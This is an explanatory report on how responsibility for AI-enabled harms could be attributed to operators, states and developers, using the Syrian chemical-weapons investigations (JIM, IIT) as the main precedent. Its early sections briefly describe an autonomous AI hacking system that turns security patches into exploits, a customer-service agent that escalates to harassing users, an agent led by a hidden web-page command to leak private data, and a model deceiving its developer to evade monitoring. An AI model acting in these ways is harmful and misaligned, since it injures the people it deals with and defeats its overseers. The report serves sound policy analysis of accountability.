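# Attributing AI-enabled harms to states and developers after the fact

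## What must be shown to attribute an AI-enabled harm?

Attribution means establishing, on stated evidence and to a stated standard of proof, who was responsible for a harmful act. Investigators have long done this for bombings, poisonings and computer intrusions. They now also have to do it for AI-enabled harms, which are harms that someone caused with an artificial-intelligence (AI) system or that such a system caused without anyone telling it to. Many of the cases are cyberattacks. The catalogue *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. The AI assisted a human attacker in 197 of them and ran the attack on its own in 25.

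When an AI system is involved in a harm, "who did it?" includes four separate questions. Which model acted, and what software was around it? Who was the operator, the person or group running the system when the harm happened? Did someone else, perhaps a government, order or pay for the operation? And what did the developer, the company or group that trained the model, do or fail to do beforehand? An investigator can have a firm answer to one of these questions and know almost nothing about another.

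Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports a case of this sort from November 2026. Google's threat analysts could describe the attacking system, which they call exploit_agent, in some detail. It links several AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The agents compare the code of widely used software before and after its maker publishes a security fix, infer the flaw from the difference, then write and launch an attack on it without human involvement. The analysts knew far less about the operators. They concluded that the operators spoke Russian because the code contained Russian-language comments, including a note on where to enter access keys, but they did not name a group or state. They were right not to, because people speak Russian in many countries and a comment in a code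 file is easy to plant as a false flag, meaning evidence that makes an act look like someone else's.

The developer's part is even harder to establish in this case, because exploit_agent used both frontier models and locally run models. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can keep records of its use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no record of its use. Even with a hosted model, the evidence is split between the victim and the provider, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains. The victim sees the hostile traffic but not the customer account behind it. The provider has logs for every account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world, so it does not know which of its many sessions to examine. Only 119 of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* name the model.

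### Technical, operational and command attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a scheme that separates the steps from the machine up to the person who gave the order. They designed it for cyber operations by states, and it has three levels:

- Technical attribution asks whose system acted. Forensic evidence has to establish that a system under a particular state's effective control carried out the operation. Malik and colleagues want several independent markers that agree, such as reused code, known servers and timing, because no single marker is enough.
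- Operational attribution asks who deployed the system. It requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured the system and switched it on.
- Command attribution asks about the commander who authorised the deployment. The test is whether that person knew or should have known what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against its unlawful use.

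The scheme produces three separate findings rather than a single score, since "a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another". Malik and colleagues apply it to three operations: Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China.

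| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The test applied in the NotPetya row looks too strict. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, partly based on code that the same hackers had used before. Most people would say that this identifies who ran the operation. Malik and colleagues still mark the operational level as undocumented, because no record has surfaced of who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine. Outsiders can rarely meet a test that depends on the accused government's own records. A more workable test would accept any reliable evidence of which unit acted.

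The scheme also has no level for the developer. That makes sense for a weapon that a state builds and fields itself, and neither Stuxnet nor NotPetya contained a modern AI model. For a harm done with a commercial model, investigators have to examine the developer's conduct in addition to the three levels.

### Misuse and uninstructed harm

The developer's importance in attribution depends largely on whether anyone intended the harm. Chocron and colleagues sort cases by the operator's intent, and they treat harm as intentional when the damage is the purpose of the deployment. One of their examples is a lone operator who used two commercial AI products to break into several Mexican government bodies. In cases like this, investigators focus on the operator and any state behind the operator.

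Harm is unintentional when the operator had a legitimate purpose but the system did damage anyway. Nobody gave an order for investigators to trace, so they look instead at what the developer knew, how it trained the model and which tests it ran. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was unintentional, and OpenAI both developed and operated the agents involved.

The absence of an instruction doesn't prove that the developer is to blame, though. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose operator tells it to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The developer and the operator who set the goal may share responsibility for that. In another example, a price-monitoring agent floods someone else's server because its operator configured it carelessly. In a third, an outsider hides a command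 on a web page, and an agent that reads it starts sending out private data. The culprit in that case is the outsider, rather than the operator or the developer.

To the victim, all of these can look the same as a deliberate attack. A malicious operator also has an obvious excuse, that the agent acted on its own. The best check on that excuse is a record of what the operator told the system to do, but with an open-weight model that record may exist only on the operator's own machines.

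*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and shows that they differ in whether they separate misuse from uninstructed harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems as an incident, which covers both without separating them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lists uninstructed harm separately. Its entries include loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must normally report such events within 15 days.

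Ordinary people seem ready to blame developers. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the developer causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part. Adding a developer to the story lowered their ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Participants also judged a developer that had ignored its safety evaluations for profit about as harshly as one that had never run any. An investigator has to distinguish these two cases, because showing that a company ignored a result requires proof that the result existed and that someone at the company saw it.

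### Why chemical weapons are the main precedent

The most extensive international experience of naming culprits despite resistance comes from the chemical attacks of the Syrian civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) establishes whether anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the OPCW ran with the United Nations, named perpetrators from 2015 until its mandate lapsed in 2017. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), a unit inside the OPCW, has done so since 2019. Like the JIM, it starts from the FFM's findings and gathers evidence on who was behind the attacks (OPCW, 2024).

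Three features of the Syrian case carry over to AI. First, the accused government denied everything; Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, records its denial over the attack on the town of Douma. Second, Russia protected it. In September 2016 a senior Russian foreign ministry official told the state news agency TASS that the JIM's accusations were not convincing and gave no grounds for sanctions, and a year later Russia used its Security Council veto to end the JIM. Third, states built an organisation to name perpetrators, then built another over the opposition of Syria and its allies, as Al-Bab (2020) recounts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls the JIM's mandate a unique undertaking in the history of UN and OPCW chemical investigations. A government responsible for an AI-run cyberattack can deny it just as flatly, and some of the most likely suspects hold Security Council vetoes.

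The parallel is weakest for the developer. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) mentions a gas cylinder with its manufacturer's details stamped into the metal, and adds that traders sell such cylinders all over the world. The manufacturer's name therefore reveals little about who dropped the cylinder. The provider of a hosted AI model differs from the cylinder's manufacturer because the model was running on the provider's computers during the attack.

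The fit is close on the other questions. The IIT's first report (OPCW, 2020) covers three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. For two of them, the team identified the weapon (an M4000 bomb containing sarin), the type of aircraft (an Su-22), the unit (the 50th Brigade of the Syrian air force's 22nd Air Division) and the airbase. It reasoned that strategic operations like these happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command. In Malik and colleagues' terms, the team established the technical level, and also the operational level if documents are not required, but left command unresolved.

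### Findings of fact and findings of law

The IIT's mandate, according to its first report, "is to establish the facts". It is not a judicial body and cannot declare a person guilty of a crime, which is for courts to decide. It also cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention, which is for the member states to decide through the OPCW's governing organs.

In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the IIT distinguishes factual findings from legal ones. A factual finding links specific human conduct to a person or entity, while a legal finding determines whether that conduct was wrongful and what liability follows. For example, "a Syrian air force helicopter dropped this cylinder" is a factual finding, and "Syria breached the Convention" is a legal one. Other fact-finders go further than the IIT. Under guidance from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, commissions of inquiry establish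 what happened, apply the law to those facts, and then determine who was responsible.

In an AI case, whether a certain account sent a model the instructions for an intrusion is a question of fact, as is whether a company released a model without testing it for a dangerous ability. Whether the company was negligent, or whether a hacker's act counts as a state's own, is a question of law. The IIT's formula fits uninstructed harm somewhat awkwardly, because it refers to human conduct and no human carried out the harmful act. Investigators can instead link someone to the earlier decisions to train, test, release and deploy the system.

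The mandate also determines whom a fact-finder may investigate beyond those who carried out the attack. The UN Security Council told the JIM to identify "perpetrators, organisers, sponsors or otherwise involved", and the OPCW reads the IIT's mandate in the same way, to cover individuals, groups, companies and governments that were directly or indirectly involved. That wording covers whoever paid for an attack. It might also cover a developer, though "otherwise involved" is a vague basis for accusing a company whose customer deceived it.

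### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be before a body may state a conclusion. Evidence that justifies naming a suspect can be far from enough to convict them.

| Standard | What it demands | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Reliable information on which a prudent person could reasonably believe the claim | Findings by most fact-finding bodies; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
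| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | Some UN inquiries; civil lawsuits in common-law countries |
| Substantial grounds | More than reasonable grounds, less than proof of guilt | Confirming charges before a trial at the International Criminal Court |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt of guilt remains | Criminal convictions |

According to OHCHR, commissions of inquiry do not use the criminal standard because they do not decide guilt. Most have adopted "reasonable grounds" or the similar "reasonable suspicion", though a few, including the 2011 commission on Libya, preferred the balance of probabilities. The standard is lower partly because investigators have less access to evidence than courts do. The IIT cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and neither could the JIM. The International Criminal Court, under its founding statute, can require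 witnesses and documents with the help of states, and must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts.

Some lawyers think "reasonable grounds" is too low a standard for grave steps. Just Security's *Does the Int'l Criminal Court Impose Too Low a Standard of Proof* argues that arresting a sitting head of government on that basis could badly disrupt a country before anyone has proved a crime, and that the judges hear only the prosecutor before they issue a warrant. The same concern applies to public accusations against a state. In practice, the IIT has gathered much more evidence than its standard seems to require. For its fifth report, on a single chlorine attack, it reviewed over 15,600 files and assessed 53 witness statements. At Ltamenah, it considered rival hypotheses and described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach. Still, the standard allows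 a finding while a plausible alternative remains, which would be a weak basis for an irreversible step such as a military strike.

The JIM's *Third report* sets out three grades of evidence: overwhelming, substantial and sufficient. Evidence is "sufficient" if it is credible and reliable enough to find that a party was involved. A graded scale suits AI cases because investigators can apply it to each question separately. Google's account of exploit_agent might rate as overwhelming on how the system works, sufficient at best on what language its operators speak, and insufficient on whether a state is behind them.

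## How did chemical-attack investigators gain and lose the power to name perpetrators?

The first UN investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had no power to name perpetrators. At the UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017), Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, recalled asking the Secretary-General in March 2013 for a team to investigate an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and identify the perpetrators. He said the Secretary-General consulted influential Council members, then offered to establish only whether anyone had used chemicals. Ja'afari used this story to argue that Western governments never wanted the truth. It also shows that Syria favoured attribution when it expected the blame to fall on rebels.

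The FFM, which the OPCW set up in 2014, also lacked the power to name perpetrators. By early 2015 it had concluded with high confidence that chlorine was being used repeatedly as a weapon in Syria. On 7 August 2015, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015) created the JIM and gave it the power to name those responsible. All 15 members voted for it, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015).

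### What resolution 2235 created

The JIM had to identify those involved in chemical attacks "to the greatest extent feasible". It could investigate only incidents that the FFM had already determined involved, or likely involved, chemical weapons. The FFM had to share all its evidence, including medical records and interview tapes, and the JIM could collect more. All parties in Syria had to give the JIM access to places, people and materials, even in areas outside the government's control.

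The UN Security Council controlled the JIM at every stage. It could not start until the Council had authorised its terms of reference. Its reports went to the Council, and any penalties would need another vote there. Its mandate lasted one year unless the Council extended it, so any of the five permanent members could end the JIM by vetoing a renewal.

Russia supported all this, and France's ambassador even described the JIM as a joint Russian and American initiative. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, told the UN Security Council in November 2017 that his government had expected professional and impartial work based on irreproachable data. He said this on a day when he vetoed the JIM's renewal, so it may not reflect what Russia thought in 2015. Russia also risked little by agreeing, because it could still veto any penalties and could let the JIM expire after a year if it disliked the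 findings. No Russian diplomat has given that as the reason, but it would explain why Syria's main ally helped create a body that might accuse Syria.

By 2017 the JIM had a three-person Leadership Panel. Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat and former senior UN peacekeeping official, headed it, and his deputies, Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl, divided the political and investigative work. The investigators worked in The Hague, where the OPCW is based, and a political office in New York kept a liaison officer in Damascus.

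The JIM did not have to investigate every attack that the FFM confirmed. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), staff first reviewed the available information and drafted a preliminary plan. The panel then decided whether to open an in-depth investigation. If it did, investigators listed possible scenarios, including any that governments had suggested, and gathered evidence on each. They repeatedly checked for circular reporting, where sources seem to agree but all got their information from the same place.

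### Findings against both sides

In 2016 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) examined nine attacks and named a perpetrator in four. It named perpetrators in two more in October 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists all six.

| Place | Date | Chemical | Party responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
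| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh | 15 and 16 September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

In the three chlorine cases, the JIM concluded that Syrian air force helicopters had dropped the devices; no rebel group was flying helicopters. At Marea, it judged that Islamic State was the only group with the ability, motive and means to use sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs.

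The Umm Hawsh finding also relied on a process of elimination. A mortar shell hit a house in the village, and two women fell ill after cleaning up the residue. The next day another shell lodged in a pavement. Shells of this type travel only one to two kilometres, and these seemed to have come from the east or south-east. Only two forces were within range. The Syrian Democratic Forces held the village, and Islamic State was attacking it from positions on three sides, including the east. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism thought it very unlikely that the defenders had shelled their own village. It also noted that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard before, while there was no evidence the defenders had.

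### Khan Shaykhun

In the last case, by far the most serious, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province, and at least 200 more survived acute exposure. The JIM began with eight scenarios and narrowed them to three. In the first, an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb that made a crater in a road. In the second, someone set off a device at the same spot to frame the government. In the third, an air strike hit a store of toxic chemicals elsewhere in the town, but the investigators found nothing linking the buildings suggested as the store to the sarin release.

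Most of the physical evidence pointed to a bomb. Experts who studied photographs and video of the crater concluded that a heavy object travelling at high speed had most likely made it. A device on the ground would have needed the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT, and the experts would have expected such a blast to do much more damage nearby, including to a metal cabinet a few metres away. Two witnesses had filmed explosions across the town between 6:42 and 6:52 a.m., with an aircraft audible in the background, and forensic institutes authenticated both videos. Laboratory work also linked the sarin to an ingredient from Syria's stockpile.

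Syria's account was inconsistent. In April the government announced that its aircraft had bombed the town with conventional weapons at around noon, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no aircraft had attacked it that day. Air force logbooks recorded flights at the time of the attack, against targets about 8 and 18 kilometres from the town. One pilot said he had flown no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. The JIM could not interview the other pilot because, according to Syria, he had later been shot down and was missing.

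The panel was "confident" that Syria was responsible, but the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism disclosed some large gaps:

- It had no specific information confirming whether a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat airbase attacked the town.
- It could not match any of the explosions in the videos to the crater.
- In 57 of the 247 patient records it received, the hospital admission times appeared to be earlier than the attack. The JIM did not investigate this, and could not tell whether it came from staging or from poor record-keeping in the chaos.
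- It did not identify anyone inside the Syrian government who had ordered or carried out the attack.

Mulet acknowledged at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) that the evidence was incomplete. The case against Syria was still strong, because a ground explosion fitted the crater badly and no witness had seen anyone place a device there. But it was circumstantial, and a government determined to reject it could point to many unresolved questions.

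### The vetoes

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Between October 2017 and April 2018, the Council voted on six proposals to extend or replace the JIM.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | US: extend for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | US: extend for a year, with changes | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
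| 16 November 2017 | Russia, China and Bolivia: extend for a year and reopen findings | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Japan: extend for a month | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |
| 10 April 2018 | US: create a new body | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |
| 10 April 2018 | Russia: create a new body, with the Council deciding who was to blame | 6 | 7 | 2 | Too few votes |

The Council first voted on extending the JIM's mandate two days before the JIM was due to publish its report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia asked to adjourn until 7 November so that members could read the report first, lost by eight votes to four, and then vetoed the extension. Other members were in a hurry because the Council had also renewed the mandate late in 2016. Uruguay's ambassador said that the JIM had been unable to operate for six months while it rebuilt its staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council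 Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia's request wasn't unreasonable in itself, since more than three weeks of the mandate remained, but Britain's ambassador objected that it made the JIM's survival depend on what the report contained.

By 16 November there were two rival drafts. The American one would have extended the JIM for a year and called on all parties to help it reach the sites of attacks. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, said her team had revised it three times to meet the concerns of Russia and other members. The Russian and Chinese draft would also have extended the JIM for a year, but it required investigators to work at the sites or, if they could not, to hold their results until a full investigation became possible. That draft would have kept the Khan Shaykhun case open until the JIM had visited the town and taken samples at Shayrat, and it called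 for a re-evaluation of the Sarmin finding.

That draft would have given an accused government an easy way to avoid blame. The government could have stopped the JIM from ever finishing the case by keeping investigators away from a site or by continuing to fight around it.

Neither side's draft passed. Russia withdrew its own after losing a vote on the order of voting, and Bolivia resubmitted it later in the meeting. The next day Nebenzia argued that three permanent members had "effectively vetoed" the draft and so were the ones who had shut the JIM down. This is wrong, because the draft received only four votes and would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

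Japan made a last attempt to extend the JIM's mandate at the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), on the evening of 17 November. Its draft would have extended the mandate for a month while the Secretary-General prepared proposals on the JIM's structure and methods. Haley pointed out that this provision was almost identical to one in Russia's own draft. Nebenzia replied that the Secretary-General could not reflect the members' diametrically opposed views, and that no extension was possible until the Council had fixed the JIM's fundamental shortcomings. Russia vetoed the draft, and the mandate expired at midnight.

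In April 2018, three days after the attack on Douma, the United States proposed a replacement. Russia vetoed it and proposed its own version, under which investigators would gather evidence but the Council would decide who was responsible. This would have let Russia veto each finding, as well as the body's survival.

### Were Russia's objections sound?

Russia's most persistent complaint was that nobody from the JIM had gone to Khan Shaykhun. The JIM gave three reasons for not going. The town was in a war zone controlled by the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist group. UN security staff warned of artillery fire and repeated air strikes, and thought that some danger would remain even if the armed groups agreed to a visit. By then, someone had also disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete.

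These are good reasons for not going in late 2017, but the loss still mattered. Mulet himself told the UN Security Council that a visit might have been valuable. The FFM had stayed away as well, and the OPCW (2017) explained that its mandate covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons, which the evidence had already established. That argument doesn't apply to the JIM, because examining the crater early could have helped to settle whether a bomb or a ground device had made it. Part of the problem was the division of labour under resolution 2235. The FFM's final report went to the Council on 30 June, almost three months after the attack, and the JIM's in-depth investigation began only after that. Syria and Russia, the governments most critical of the missing visit, were also partly responsible for the danger because they were conducting air strikes in Idlib.

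Russia's complaint about sampling at Shayrat airbase was more reasonable. A JIM team spent up to three days there in October 2017 with three OPCW experts. They checked logbooks, interviewed personnel and photographed munitions, but deliberately took no samples. The JIM reasoned that a single chemical bomb would leave little trace on a base of about ten square kilometres unless investigators knew where to look. That is true of the base as a whole, but the team could have sampled the obvious places, such as the areas where crews load bombs. Since the team was already there, this would have taken little extra effort, and it would have removed one of Russia's best arguments. A positive result would have been powerful evidence. A negative one would have proved very little and could not have cleared Syria, because the JIM's finding did not depend on the aircraft having come from Shayrat.

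Nebenzia accused the JIM of relying on dubious testimony from opposition groups and even terrorists, but it also interviewed Syrian officials, airbase personnel and one of the pilots. Its best reply is that laboratories found the same telltale sarin impurities in samples the FFM received from the Syrian government and in those from non-governmental organisations. The government is very unlikely to have planted evidence against itself. Russia's criticism is stronger for the bomb fragments. Unidentified people had removed them from the crater, and there was no chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when. The JIM accepted that this reduced their value as proof.

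In October 2017, Nebenzia said that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. The JIM had never promised to meet that standard. It based its finding on "sufficient credible and reliable evidence", which matches the lowest of its three grades, and it called several steps in its reasoning only "most likely". But the JIM had published its evidence standards in early 2016, and Russia voted to renew it that November, when the same objection would have applied.

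Nebenzia also argued that the bombing was physically impossible, because an unguided bomb could not have landed more than five kilometres to the side of the aircraft. The JIM's weapons expert thought that a bomb could reach the town from five to nine kilometres away, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path. A rough calculation supports the expert on distance. Another JIM expert estimated that the bomb fell from at least 4,000 metres. A fall from 4,000 metres takes about 29 seconds, during which a bomb released at 250 metres per second would travel about seven kilometres forward, ignoring air resistance. But the aircraft would have to be flying roughly towards the town. The American and French governments said that it flew directly over Khan Shaykhun, while a map given to the JIM showed it looping no closer than about five kilometres away. The JIM did not publish a calculation for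 either path, so it answered this objection less fully than the others.

### Method or result?

Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns about method. Egypt wanted the JIM to visit sites and collect samples itself, China and Kazakhstan wanted better working methods, and Ethiopia doubted that the JIM had been ready to reach its conclusion. Yet Egypt, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia all voted for Japan's proposed extension, and China only abstained. Egypt's ambassador argued that the Council should consider the JIM's renewal separately from the content of its reports. That seems right, since investigators who could lose their mandate over an unpopular finding have a strong incentive to avoid making one.

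Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the UN Security Council that it was impossible to consider extending the JIM's mandate without considering the report's conclusions. Russia's draft singled out two findings, on Khan Shaykhun and Sarmin, both against the Syrian government. The Sarmin objection raised a real question of method, because in the JIM's account a barrel bomb fell from a great height into a ventilation shaft barely wider than the bomb. Nebenzia noted that the JIM had called this unlikely.

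Haley accused Russia of finding flaws only when the JIM blamed Syria. This is a little unfair, because Nebenzia also attacked the finding against Islamic State at Umm Hawsh. He told the Council that the only evidence for it was the group's past use of mustard gas, which he called ridiculous. He was wrong about the evidence, because the JIM relied mostly on the shells' range and direction and the positions of the two forces. But he made this objection after the JIM had blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun, and Russia did not ask to reopen the Umm Hawsh case.

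Russia's vote to renew the JIM's mandate in November 2016 is better evidence in its favour. The JIM had already blamed Syria for three chlorine attacks, so an unwelcome finding was not enough on its own to make Russia end the mandate. The Khan Shaykhun attack was worse for both governments than the chlorine attacks because it involved a nerve agent, killed about 100 people, and suggested that some of Syria's stockpile had escaped a disarmament programme that Russia had helped to launch and often praised.

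The result seems to have mattered more to Russia than the method. If the method had been its main concern, Russia could have supported Japan's draft, which offered a review of the investigators' methods in exchange for extending their mandate by one month and did not require Russia to accept anything in the report.

### How the renewal rule favoured the veto

The JIM's one-year mandate made Russia's veto much more powerful, because Russia could close the JIM by blocking its renewal. A veto can't normally reverse a decision the Council has already made, so closing a JIM with an open-ended mandate would have required nine votes and no veto from another permanent member. Russia's own draft received four votes.

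The timing made things worse because, in both 2016 and 2017, the JIM blamed Syria shortly before its mandate expired, so Russia could respond by bargaining over the mandate's renewal. The 2016 delay in renewing it had already driven away experienced staff. When the JIM closed, the OPCW was still examining more than 60 other alleged attacks and had just concluded that sarin was more than likely used at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. The JIM never got to investigate who was responsible for any of them.

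An open-ended mandate might not have been possible in 2015, though. Russia could have vetoed resolution 2235 itself, and may have supported it only because it could end the JIM later. A single term of about five years would have been a reasonable compromise to seek. Russia could still have refused a second term, but the investigators could have published several reports before any vote on renewal.

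## Can an attribution body work without the Security Council?

An attribution body can work without the UN Security Council, as the IIT has since 2019, but it gives up the Council's power to order a state to cooperate. After Russia's vetoes ended the JIM in 2017, the governments that wanted to keep naming perpetrators turned to the OPCW. The OPCW was well suited to host such a body because its highest organ, the Conference of the States Parties, gives each member state one vote, with no vetoes.

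### The June 2018 decision

In the spring of 2018, 65 of the OPCW's 193 members, just over a third, asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). It was only the fourth such session in the organisation's 21 years (Hart, *Confrontation at the OPCW*, 2018). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference should seek consensus on matters of substance, but if members cannot reach it within 24 hours, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

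The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that the Conference adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June 2018. According to McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, another 26 states abstained. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the draft needed 71 and passed comfortably. If they had counted, it would have needed 88 and failed. Opposition extended well beyond Syria's closest allies to include India, South Africa, the Philippines and Botswana.

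The key provision of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), paragraph 10, requires the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, to set up "arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat must do so "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. It may investigate an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) has not already reported on the case. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) therefore could not reopen the Khan Shaykhun case to confirm or correct the JIM's finding.

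Paragraph 10 applies only to Syria. Paragraph 19 calls for identifying the perpetrators of any attack on a member's territory but assigns the job to no one. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the Conference in November 2025 that universal attribution had been "out of the question" in 2018. He said member states would have to decide case by case on any such investigation outside Syria. Under paragraph 20, a state investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW for experts to help identify the culprit, but this is of little use when that state is the main suspect.

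Opponents had a second chance to stop the work when the OPCW voted on its 2019 budget. In October 2018 the budget won 27 votes to 5 in the Executive Council, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all 41 members. The full Conference passed it in November by 99 votes to 27, and rejected a proposal from Russia and China for a working group to review how the Secretariat would carry out the decision. The IIT is much harder to close than the JIM was. Its mandate has no expiry date, so ending it would take a two-thirds vote of the Conference, whereas Russia could end the JIM by voting against its renewal.

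The IIT depends partly on voluntary contributions, which is a weakness. By March 2026 the OPCW's Trust Fund for Syria Missions had received €64 million in contributions and pledges, according to *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (OPCW, 2026). Contributors include the European Union and 28 states, all of which had voted for the June 2018 decision. This doesn't show that donors influence the findings, and the fund pays for more than the IIT. But an attribution body would look more independent if every member paid for it through the regular budget.

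### Was the decision lawful?

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argues that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power. It also argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no part of the OPCW a mandate to assign responsibility, so members would have to amend the treaty first. Syria and Iran likewise argued that the decision to give the OPCW this role went beyond the Convention.

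The first objection, that only the Security Council can attribute responsibility, is weak. Naming a perpetrator does not coerce anyone, and states, alone or together, can decide whether to impose sanctions regardless of what an investigator concludes. In September 2017, the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria blamed the Syrian air force for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun without the Security Council's permission. Even Orakhelashvili (2020), who concludes in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the decision was unlawful, accepts that establishing liability is not inherently the Security Council's monopoly.

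The treaty argument is more serious. Supporters relied on Article VIII of the Convention, under which the Conference oversees implementation, acts to promote the treaty's purpose and reviews compliance. The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons, and it is hard to review compliance with that ban without asking who used them. Under the same article, the Secretariat carries out functions "delegated to it by the Conference".

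Orakhelashvili replies that an organisation can delegate only the kinds of task that its treaty covers. He thinks attribution is a different kind of task from the OPCW's inspections, because it concerns what a state did in a war rather than whether it possesses chemical weapons. He allows that the Conference could arguably set up a body to make such findings, but he thinks it cannot give the job to the Secretariat, whose role under the treaty is mostly technical and advisory.

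This reading of the Convention seems too narrow. The part of the treaty's Verification Annex on investigating alleged use requires inspectors to report anything they learn that might help identify where the weapons came from. The decision cites that part in its preamble and uses similar language about "origin" in paragraph 10. Still, tracing a weapon's origin is not quite the same as naming the air force unit that dropped it. Supporters have the better legal argument, but a reasonable lawyer could disagree, and no court has ruled on the question.

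Amending the Convention would in theory have settled the matter, but under Article XV a single vote against an amendment of this kind defeats it. Requiring an amendment would therefore have given Syria, the accused government, a veto that it did not have in the Security Council.

The members' actions since 2018 also support the decision. In July 2020 the Executive Council accepted the main findings of the IIT's first report (Anthony, *Strengthening Global Regimes*, 2020). Three years later the Conference adopted a text commending the team's work (OPCW, 2023). Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, was still making the same objection in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

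India had a different concern. It said the decision gave the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*. The criticism is fair, because neither the Executive Council nor the UN Secretary-General has to approve the IIT reports they receive for consideration. Orakhelashvili similarly asks what would happen if a finding were wrong and the Conference could not agree to say so. Requiring the Executive Council's approval would be a poor solution, because 14 of its 41 members could then block any finding. Review by outside forensic experts before publication would be better, since it would test the evidence without giving governments a vote on the result.

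Deciding by vote also had a political downside. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the OPCW's review conference in late 2018 ended without an agreed document, partly because members disagreed over attribution. That downside seems acceptable, because the alternative was to leave dozens of attacks without any international finding on who was responsible. States that want to attribute AI-enabled harms would find this harder, because they have no comparable treaty that bans the conduct and already has inspectors.

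### Five reports

The IIT began work in June 2019. By January 2026 it had published five reports covering seven attacks.

| Report | Place | Date of attack | Agent | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
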